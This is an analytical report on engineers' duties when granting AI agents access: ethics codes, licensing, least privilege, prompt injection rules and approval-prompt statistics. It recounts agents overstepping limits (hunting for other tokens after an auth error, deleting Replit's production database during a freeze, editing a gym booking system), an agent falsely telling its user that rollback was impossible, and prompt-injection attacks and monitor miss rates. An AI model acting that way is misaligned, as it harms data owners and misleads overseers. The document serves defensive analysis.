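Clause 2.6 requires an engineer to judge whether an assignment is feasible, whether it is a good idea and whether she is competent to do it. If she finds that she lacks necessary expertise, even halfway through, she must tell her employer or client, who can wait while she learns, find someone else or drop the project. If the pharmacy's engineer knows databases thoroughly but has never tested an agent against hostile emails, she isn't yet competent for this assignment, however senior she is.

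The engineer needn't understand why the model behaves as it does, but she needs to know how to limit what the agent can reach and how to check that the limits hold. Even Anthropic and its contractor got this wrong, which suggests that competence includes having a second person check the connection between the model and the other system.

Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code also allows engineers to approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and passes appropriate tests. The pharmacy's engineer didn't write the model or the agent software, but by connecting them to the database she approves them for that use. Suppose she tries the agent on 30 emails and it handles all of them correctly. An agent that mishandles one email in a hundred would pass this test about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). If the pharmacy gets 200 emails a day, that agent would make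 about two mistakes daily. She would need around 300 emails without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred, and even then only for emails like the ones she tried. A short demonstration would convince many people, but it isn't enough for a well-founded belief.

Several other clauses apply to the credential itself. Managers must make sure engineers know the employer's procedures for protecting passwords and confidential files, and engineers must help their colleagues learn them. A company with no policy on where agents may find tokens has therefore neglected something the profession asked for in 1999.

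Engineers must also disclose any danger that they reasonably believe their software poses to users or the public. Under a similar IEEE rule, engineers promise to put public safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. If the pharmacy's engineer finds in testing that a cleverly written email can redirect another patient's medicine, she can't just note it in a file and go ahead. Whom she should tell, and what to do if that person ignores her, depends on how responsibility is divided inside the company.

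### Whether clause 2.5 forbids most agents

Clause 2.5 of the ACM Code is about evaluating systems and their risks. It calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning systems. It then adds that a system whose future risks "cannot be reliably predicted" needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Somebody who takes this literally could argue as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably predict the future risks of a language model agent.
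2. An organisation should deploy such a system only if somebody frequently reassesses its risks.
3. Most organisations that use agents don't do this.
4. So most current deployments of agents violate the ACM Code.

*Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for ACM's technology policy committee in Europe, supports the first premise. It states that agents "can evolve unpredictably" and operate beyond meaningful human control. The second premise is a fair paraphrase of the clause. The third is a guess that seems likely to be true of the many people who install a coding agent on a laptop and never look at its settings again, and less likely to be true of a bank.

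The clause's drafting history suggests that it covers models that stay fixed between versions, as most language models do. This counts against one of several replies a more lenient reader could make, that the clause concerns systems that change themselves. Both drafts of the Code compared in ACM (2017) called for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems", but the final text replaced this with "machine learning systems", which includes models that have stopped learning. An agent can also evolve in use while its model stays the same, for example when someone gives it another tool or customers start writing different emails.

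The lenient reader might also argue that engineers can predict an agent's risks, since they know what kinds of misbehaviour to expect and roughly how often, but this is a better answer to Matthias than it is here. The earlier of the two drafts covered systems whose future risks "are unpredictable". ACM changed the wording to risks that people cannot reliably predict, which would seem to include risks they can estimate only roughly. Gray Swan's cheating rates are rough estimates of this kind. An engineer who claims she can predict the harm reliably is still subject to clause 2.9, under which the best option may be not to build a system whose misuse or harm is predictable.

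The best argument for leniency rests on the word "should". *ACM Code of Ethics*, the drafters' article in Communications of the ACM, explains that they preferred "should" to "must" because the Code is aspirational and its principles can conflict. If two principles each said "must" and an engineer could obey only one, she would violate the Code whatever she did. The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" only three times. The final version of clause 2.5 uses "must" for the duty to report major risks, but still uses "should" for deployment. Unlike the pharmacy, a charity that translates emergency calls during a flood might therefore be justified in using an agent that it has no time to reassess, as long as it can explain why.

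Even read literally, then, the clause lets engineers connect an agent to other systems if they frequently reassess the risks. ACM doesn't define "frequent", but a sensible minimum would be to reassess whenever the model, the tools or the agent's permissions change, and at regular intervals in between. A company that can't afford to do this should not deploy the agent.

An engineer can also make the condition much easier to meet by reducing the agent's access. With the limited tool, the pharmacy's engineer still can't reliably predict what the agent will try to do, but she can predict that, at worst, it will enter 50 wrong addresses in a day. The pharmacy can reverse all of them, though perhaps not before some parcels have gone out. With unrestricted write access, she can predict neither the agent's behaviour nor the size of the loss. The clause is therefore hardest to meet when privileged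 access is broad, as it should be.

Neither association appears to have revised its code for agents. ACM still uses its 2018 text, and the last known revision by IEEE (2020) came before language model agents were in general use. AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, adapted its code from ACM's. The brief by Bellogín and colleagues is the nearest thing to official guidance, but it covers gaps in European regulation, not what an individual engineer should do. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), the announcement that accompanied it, likewise calls for continuous oversight by regulators. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) has moved faster, overhauling its code of conduct in April 2026, partly because of AI.

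### Who has to obey

ACM intends its Code for all computing professionals, but it can discipline only its own members, and software engineers don't need to be members to work. Under its enforcement procedures as of 2022, ACM can respond to a violation with anything from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. The chair of its ethics committee can decline to pursue a complaint. If a case reaches the full Council, ACM's governing body, three-quarters of all Council members must agree to impose a sanction. ACM may also turn away a complaint when another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter, or when a lawsuit or government investigation is under way, and a serious accident with an agent would often meet one of those conditions.

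Few people complain under the Code. According to an early 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, ACM had received five to ten such complaints a year since 2018, and only two to five of these were within the Code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about its publications, for problems such as plagiarism, came to about 100 a year. ACM also can't redress harm to individuals, according to the article. If a pharmacy customer complained, ACM might eventually expel the engineer, provided she was a member, but it couldn't get the customer the medicine.

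The codes, then, bind hardly anyone through penalties, but that doesn't settle whether engineers ought to follow them. The Software Engineering Code bases its obligations on the engineer's humanity and on the special care owed to people the work affects, and neither depends on belonging to an association. If it is wrong to put strangers' medicine at risk with an untested agent, it was wrong before ACM published a code. Although an association can't create duties for engineers who never agreed to its rules, it can publish a description of the duties they already have, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

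Some clauses describe such duties more plausibly than others. Almost anyone would include avoiding harm and helping to repair it. Reassessing an unpredictable system follows fairly directly from avoiding harm. Volunteering for good causes, which the codes also encourage, is admirable but probably optional. The codes also warn against mechanical use. The preamble to the Software Engineering Code rejects the idea that its clauses divide acceptable from unacceptable conduct in every practical situation, and it tells engineers not to use single clauses in isolation to justify an error. So the pharmacy's engineer can't excuse broad access by pointing out that no clause mentions database permissions.

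### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code without penalties could still do some good if it influenced its readers. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a control group of 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM Code, showed them a short version of it and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas on subjects such as user data, code quality and the duty to report problems.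 For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. In one case, based on a dispute between Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo, developers could take code home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Of the professionals who had seen the Code, 41 of 49 chose to stay late, compared with 47 of 56 in the control group (84% in both). Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full Code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page describing the company did not change the result.

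This is weaker evidence against codes than it might seem. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM Code with a general appeal to ethics. With only about 50 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 76%, but could easily miss a rise from 50% to 60%. On a second dilemma, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the Code chose the first option, against 50% of those who didn't, but even this gap was not significant once the researchers corrected for running many tests. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do at work, and none of the dilemmas involved giving a program access to anything. In other professions, several experiments have found that codes reduce unethical choices, while others have found no effect.

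The result still makes it unlikely that showing engineers a code has a large effect on its own. Only 39 of the 105 professionals even knew that ACM had a code of ethics.

One dilemma produced a more encouraging side result. It resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing (p = 0.013). This doesn't prove that knowing about the scandal changed anyone's mind, because students who follow the news may be more careful people. But it suggests that an engineer who has read about PocketOS might be more careful with tokens than one who has read clause 2.9. McNamara and colleagues also cite an older study by Harrington, in which codes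 had little effect on whether employees misused computers, while a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one. If that holds for agents, believing that "the agent did it" may do more damage than not knowing the codes.

### Licensing engineers

Doctors also have codes of ethics, but a doctor who ignores one can lose the right to practise. Software engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether they should face the same penalty.

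Texas began licensing software engineers as a distinct group in 1998. In 1999 ACM's Council opposed licensing because it thought this was premature and would do little to make software more reliable. ACM also withdrew from its joint work with the IEEE Computer Society, because it thought the work was leading towards licences. The national council that sets engineering exams in the United States introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few developers needed a licence, because many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products.

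Canadian provinces license engineers too, and have traditionally reserved the title "engineer" for people with a licence. But many people there write software without a licence under other job titles, and Alberta changed its law in 2023 to let unlicensed people call themselves software engineers. So licensing has been tried in software for a long time, but seldom in a form that could stop unlicensed people from doing the work.

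The law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that AI makes a compulsory licence for engineers necessary. In her view, harmful AI results from engineering decisions that companies have commercial reasons to make badly. Regulators lack the expertise to correct these decisions, and courts usually get involved too late or not at all. Engineers have the expertise, but their employers can overrule them. A licence, she argues, would give engineers a strong reason to refuse shoddy work, because they could lose their livelihood for it, and their employers couldn't easily find licensed replacements who would agree to do it.

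Under her proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products, while academic research and open-source work would stay exempt. A federal board that included members of the public would set detailed standards and discipline engineers who violated them. People harmed by an engineer's work could also sue for malpractice, and courts would judge the engineer by the care customary in the profession. The law professor Bryan Choi has examined this standard and doubts that it suits AI.

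Sharma's most useful example is the collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkway in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change by word of mouth, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. He argued afterwards that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. An agent's connection to a database also involves several parties who can each assume that another has checked it. Someone who had to sign for the whole connection would have good reason to find out what the token permits.

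Critics of licensing object that professions use it to keep competitors out. Sharma accepts that some licences are absurd, noting that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She replies that even the harshest critics accept licensing where customers can't judge the quality of the work, and proposes that half of the board should be people who don't practise AI engineering. She also admits that state medical boards lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly. She recommends better funding, though this is hard to get.

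Another objection, close to ACM's in 1999, is that AI engineering has no settled standards for an examiner to test. Sharma calls the existing ones, including the ACM Code, "threadbare" next to medical guidelines, but sees this as a reason to professionalise, because organised professions produce standards. Her main evidence is medicine, which improved greatly after licensing. But bacteriology also developed in the same period, and her history can't show how much of the improvement came from licences. After a quarter of a century, the lack of standards is also a weaker reason for ACM to call licensing "premature", especially since clause 3.7 of its own Code gives professionals a duty to develop missing standards of care for society's infrastructure.

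The more serious difficulty is that Sharma did not design her licence with engineers who grant access in mind. She is certain that AI engineering includes training models, and would leave the board to decide what else it includes. She also writes that AI systems are "generally not self-executing", which is no longer true of the agents that companies use every day. A licence only for people who train models would miss Crane, the pharmacy's engineer and nearly everyone else who decides what an agent can access. Extending it to everyone who connects a model to something would cover most working programmers and any clerk who can install an agent, which is more people than any board could supervise.

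A narrower rule seems more workable. The law could let anyone connect an agent to ordinary systems, but require a qualified person to inspect and sign for any connection that lets an agent alter medical records, move large sums of money or control physical equipment. The pharmacy's engineer might well need that signature before giving her agent write access to patients' records. The codes of ethics don't contain a standard for the inspection, so the person signing would have to use the security rules for agents.

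## The security rules for granting access, and how far engineers follow them

Anyone approving an agent's access to medical records could check it against many existing rules. The most useful is least privilege, which is decades older than language models. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out for both users and programs in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

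The main reason given for least privilege was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. If a program can only read a table, no typing mistake, thief or misunderstanding can make it empty the table, so engineers don't have to predict what will go wrong. Least privilege also helps investigators, because if only two programs can delete a table, they have only two to examine.

### The confused deputy

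Least privilege isn't enough when a program works for several people who have different rights. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

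A confused deputy is a program that holds authority for one purpose and ends up using it for someone else's. The pharmacy's agent could easily become one. Any customer might write in about a new address, so the agent may need to change any customer's record. Trimming its permissions won't stop it from changing one customer's address because of an email from another.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a larger example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. Because everything was done under a trusted identity, the logs look normal and it is harder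 to explain later what happened.

The usual remedy is to allow each action only if the person who asked for it has the right to take it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, recommends that a tool acting for a user connect to other systems as that user, with as few permissions as possible. At the pharmacy, the customer would log in, and ordinary software would then give the address tool a credential that works only on that customer's record, so the model could not choose a different one.

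### Why language models strain both rules

To apply least privilege, an engineer has to list the permissions a task needs. An engineer can do this for a program that sends invoices by reading its code. But an agent's steps vary from one run to the next, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this happens even when the prompts are identical. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. An engineer who can't tell which permissions an agent will need is tempted to grant every permission it might need.

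Unneeded permissions are also more dangerous when given to an agent. In an ordinary program, a permission that no code uses has no effect unless an attacker gets in, but an agent may try using it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Nobody had attacked the agent. It was trying to finish its task, much like the agent at PocketOS.

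The confused deputy problem is harder to fix in a language model because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software divides text. Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, so a programmer could have added a check on the name. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably weight instructions by their source. An agent that reads a web page may therefore follow an instruction written there.

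Willison named this weakness "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats part of a customer's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all of them.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, though. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto mode, where a separate model-based check can block the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a similar check in OpenAI's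 own coding tool, 5.83% succeeded.

That is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is fixed. Ten attempts at one scenario are closer to one test than to ten, and zero failures in 72 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. The testers also tuned the attacks against an older model, while a real attacker can tune them against the current one. Willison responds in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he would love the claim to be true but wants more independent confirmation.

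He has long argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. Attackers can keep trying, and if each of 100 different attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time. An agent's accidental mistakes aren't aimed at the gaps in a check, so a check that stops 99% of them is a large improvement. Attacks and accidents call for different standards, and some of the disagreements between the rules for agents arise because the rules were written with one or the other in mind.

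### The rules written for agents

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. It traces the weakness to three causes. An agent may have tools it doesn't need, such as a document reader that can also delete documents. Its tools may have permissions they don't need, such as a database account that can change records when the agent only has to read them. Or the agent may have too much autonomy and carry out a serious action without anyone's approval.

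OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email but can also send messages, so a malicious email could get it to forward private messages to an attacker. The engineer could choose a tool that only reads mail, give it a credential that only permits reading, or require the person to press "send". Any one of these would prevent the theft. Logging the assistant's actions and limiting how many it can take per hour would only reduce the damage.

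OWASP also advises engineers to avoid open-ended tools such as a shell where possible. Few people who use coding agents follow this advice, because the shell is much of what makes those agents useful. A more practical recommendation is to let the system that receives a request decide whether to allow it, without relying on the model's judgement. Saltzer and Schroeder's similar principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object.

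In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, with input from over 100 security researchers and others. According to the security company Aikido, the list introduces a principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege to cover how much an agent may do on its own, as well as what it may access. The list also covers misuse of identities. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* gives two examples. In one, a managing agent passes its full access to a helper with a narrow job. In the other, an agent keeps credentials from one session and misuses them in the next.

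OWASP updated its main list of security risks for language models in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Prompt injection came first even though relatively few cases have been recorded, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out. The ranking method helps to explain this, as Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% and data from 7,714 incidents for only 25%.

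The top ranking is therefore mostly a judgement about what could happen. It may still be right, since victims of data theft don't always notice. Excessive agency seems to have firmer support. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record on this risk. Either way, the practical advice is to limit what an agent can reach once something has misled it.

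#### Willison's trifecta and Meta's rule

Willison's own rule is meant to prevent data theft. He argues that an agent is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, because an attacker can plant an instruction in the content to send them the data. Nobody can reliably stop the model from following such instructions, so the engineer has to remove one of the three. Willison generally recommends removing the ability to send information out, since this reduces the agent's usefulness the least.

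Meta's Rule of Two builds on this. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's rule covers destructive actions as well as theft, since deleting a database counts as changing things. Meta accepts human approval as a safeguard, whereas Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination altogether.

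Neither rule protects against an agent's own mistakes. Nothing in Crane's or Abdelwahab's account suggests that hostile text played any part at PocketOS, so the agent there seems to have had only two of Meta's three properties, which the rule allows. Meta acknowledges this limit and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, but an engineer in a hurry could easily treat it as sufficient.

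#### Government guidance

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is the strictest. The agencies say that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They want each agent to have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done. A person must approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

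The limit to low-risk tasks is hard to apply, because a task can look harmless and still go wrong for somebody else. Most people would call booking a gym class low-risk. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer, who had not agreed to the assistant's use, from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

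The agencies may not intend the limit to be permanent. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended starting with lower-risk uses before expanding what agents are allowed to do. On that reading, the agencies advise widening access as experience justifies it, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends roughly the same.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its centre for AI standards has published an analysis of public responses on agent security. OpenAI's guide and the joint guidance refer to NIST's older work on zero trust, the practice of checking every request, even one from inside the organisation's network. So far, engineers who want detailed rules for agents will find more of them at OWASP than at NIST.

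#### Comparing the rules on one agent

If the pharmacy's agent could read customers' emails, had general write access to the database and could send replies, it would fail all of these tests, but the failures would need different fixes.

| Source | Why the agent fails | A repair that would satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | It can change every record when each task concerns one | A tool that changes one address, for a customer who has logged in |
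| Willison | It combines private data, strangers' emails and outgoing messages | The agent drafts replies but can't send them |
| Meta | It has all three properties | A clerk approves each change and each reply |
| OpenAI | It changes records and contacts customers without an independent check | A separate policy or person approves those actions |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Patients' records are sensitive | The agent answers questions about opening hours instead |

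Willison's fix would still let a malicious email redirect someone's medicine, because his rule addresses data theft. Meta's would prevent this if the clerk paid attention, but it would use up some of the two hours a day that the agent was meant to save. OWASP's is the most useful of the five because it keeps most of the benefit and doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. The agencies' fix is the safest, but the manager is least likely to accept it.

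The sharpest disagreement is about agents used inside a company. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on production systems with as few interruptions as possible, provided that engineers filter out untrustworthy inputs. The agencies would require a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand. The agencies have the better case, because Meta's design protects against attackers, and no attacker was involved in the deletion at PocketOS or the incidents in Anthropic's internal log.

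People also disagree about whether one model may guard another. Willison prefers fixed technical limits and praised an OpenAI setting that restricts outgoing network requests, because no AI system decides whether to apply it. OpenAI accepts review by a model as one layer of protection, but never as the only one against effects that must not happen automatically. The agencies recommend having a second agent check new tasks, alongside other controls.

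### The code freeze at Replit

All of these sources except Willison's trifecta, which is narrower, recommend that engineers enforce limits outside the model. An incident in July 2025 shows why. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who runs a community for software companies, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform where people build and run software by describing what they want. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. Fortune reported at the time that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

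An engineer can freeze a database by revoking every credential that allows changes to it. A program that then tries to delete a table gets an error, whatever its instructions. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only in the text the model received, since the agent still had working access to the database. The instruction could make a deletion less likely, but nothing blocked a deletion once the model requested it.

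Replit's response fits this reading. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced changes to the platform rather than a better-worded instruction. One was an automatic separation between development and production databases, and another was a mode in which people can plan with the agent without putting their code at risk. Replit ran the platform and could probably have built that separation more easily than Lemkin could, which is a reason to count its design among the causes.

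The agent also generated a false statement that Lemkin couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered the data himself, and told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

Kouremetis's tests showed that written instructions help, but OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense." An engineer who only writes "do not touch production" makes a disaster less likely but does not limit the damage it could do.

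### What engineers actually do

The best figures on everyday practice come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, until recently, Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file change and every shell command. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

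A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97. Testing whether people notice the harmful ones requires knowing which those are. Anthropic arranged a study in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

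Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so in this study adding human review to the check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Another 110 would have got past both.

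The testers weren't working on their own projects, so engineers with a real database at stake would probably do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Even if real engineers were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Users may confirm a warning blindly, as Meta acknowledges, and this weakens every rule that relies on a person's approval. Yet approval is the main way to satisfy the Rule of Two when an agent needs all three properties. People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste or design rather than safety, but the difference suggests that asking rarely, about things that matter, works better than asking constantly.

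Many users have stopped the questions. Anthropic reports the following about Claude Code:

- 25% of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off.
- 62% of users have either switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

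The 62% combines two quite different choices, since someone who stops the prompts for one harmless command gives up little oversight. The rules written in advance are more worrying than they look. About 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. That permission is nearly as broad in practice, because such a program can do almost anything the user can.

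Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells Claude Code and published them to explain why auto mode would replace approval prompts as the default. The counts of what users do come from records of real use and are hard to dismiss. Its comparison of real sessions in the two modes is more doubtful. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more of the dangerous work, and would look worse even if both safeguards were equally good.

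#### Shared credentials

No comparable figures seem to exist for how many agents use a person's own credentials. The practice must be common, given how much a coding agent with a shell can reach on its user's laptop. Anthropic lists an internal incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting service GitHub to a shared computing cluster. OpenAI advises companies to issue agents short-lived credentials for each task and to avoid giving them long-lived or shared passwords or keys.

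Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites some indirect evidence, a 2025 survey for SailPoint in which 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, 39% said agents had accessed systems without authorisation and 23% said someone had tricked an agent into revealing credentials. SailPoint sells software for managing identities and access, so it gains customers when companies worry about this. "Unintended actions" could also mean anything from a misfiled email to a lost database, so the survey is some evidence that the problem is widespread but almost none of how serious it is.

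### Why engineers loosen the limits

Engineers who switch off approval prompts can reasonably complain that there are too many of them. Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to the prompts, often in the middle of other work. Nobody makes that many decisions well. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people will apply a protection routinely and correctly only if it is easy to use. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiredness with the prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

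Tight limits also make agents much less useful. A sandbox is safe, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. Even Willison, who has spent years warning about prompt injection, wrote in 2025 that he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible. At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) than non-users. The mode may account for only part of the difference, since the keenest engineers may have adopted it first.

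Controls that make legitimate work difficult can leave a company less safe. OpenAI warns that they may drive people to tools the company doesn't supervise at all. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in companies using them, but its warning is plausible, and the behaviour of Claude Code's users supports it.

Vendors make many of these decisions by choosing the default settings. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes agent software, including the popular personal assistant OpenClaw, whose sandboxes are off unless the user turns them on. Sophos sells security products, but this claim is easy to check in the software's documentation. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A user on one of these plans who had never chosen a setting could have gone from having a person approve each command in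 July to having a model do it in September.

For most users, that change is probably an improvement. The automated check isn't subject to fatigue, and Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that they can't influence the decision. But in early 2026 it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but still tells engineers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

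None of these complaints is a strong reason against limiting credentials. Approval prompts interrupt an engineer all day, but replacing a powerful token with a weaker one, or moving it off the machine where the agent runs, is mostly a one-off job. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts outside production, with strict spending limits. An engineer who does this can let the agent run for hours without approval prompts, and a bad command will at worst destroy a test system.

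## How much care is reasonable

An engineer could keep adding safeguards to an agent until the money ran out. Access tokens with narrow permissions, sandboxes, approval prompts and logs all reduce the risk, but none of them removes it. At some point she has done enough, and the law usually calls this reasonable care.

Reasonable care is the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the same situation. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi explains that the standard depends on how people should behave, which may differ from how they usually do. The law expects the same care of a newly licensed teenager as of a racing driver. An AI developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but needn't keep up with new research that few people have put into practice. By the same reasoning, an engineer who connects an agent to a database in December 2026 should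 know about least privilege and prompt injection, but needn't have read the previous week's papers.

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the United States has no single federal standard of care for AI, and courts will probably assemble one from various sources.

### The Learned Hand test

The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge. In January 1944, the Anna C lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines, but the lines failed soon afterwards. The Anna C drifted off with five other barges and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but it sank because nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left the previous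 afternoon.

The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless in leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of similar cases, found no general rule in them and explained why there couldn't be one. What an owner must do depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

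B < P × L

Hand didn't put numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded in wartime and that crews moving barges in a hurry were likely to make mistakes. But he also held that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and that the bargee had to go ashore sometimes. The court required somebody on board during daylight working hours and left open what the owner had to do at night.

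The owner therefore had to allow for other people's carelessness, much as an engineer has to allow for an agent's mistakes. But the bargee's absence didn't cause the barges to break loose, so the court reduced the owner's compensation only for the sinking, not for the collision. Similarly, an engineer might be blameless for a deletion that nobody could have prevented, but careless for not keeping a backup that would have avoided part of the loss.

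Economists later made Hand's remark into a more exact test. Since a precaution seldom removes a whole risk, the test compares the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that this test differs somewhat from the one Hand used.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 runs a year, and each run has a 1 in 20,000 chance of destroying data worth $400,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The expected loss is

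1,000 × 1/20,000 × $400,000 = $20,000 a year

In about 19 years out of 20 the company will lose nothing, and in the other it will lose $400,000.

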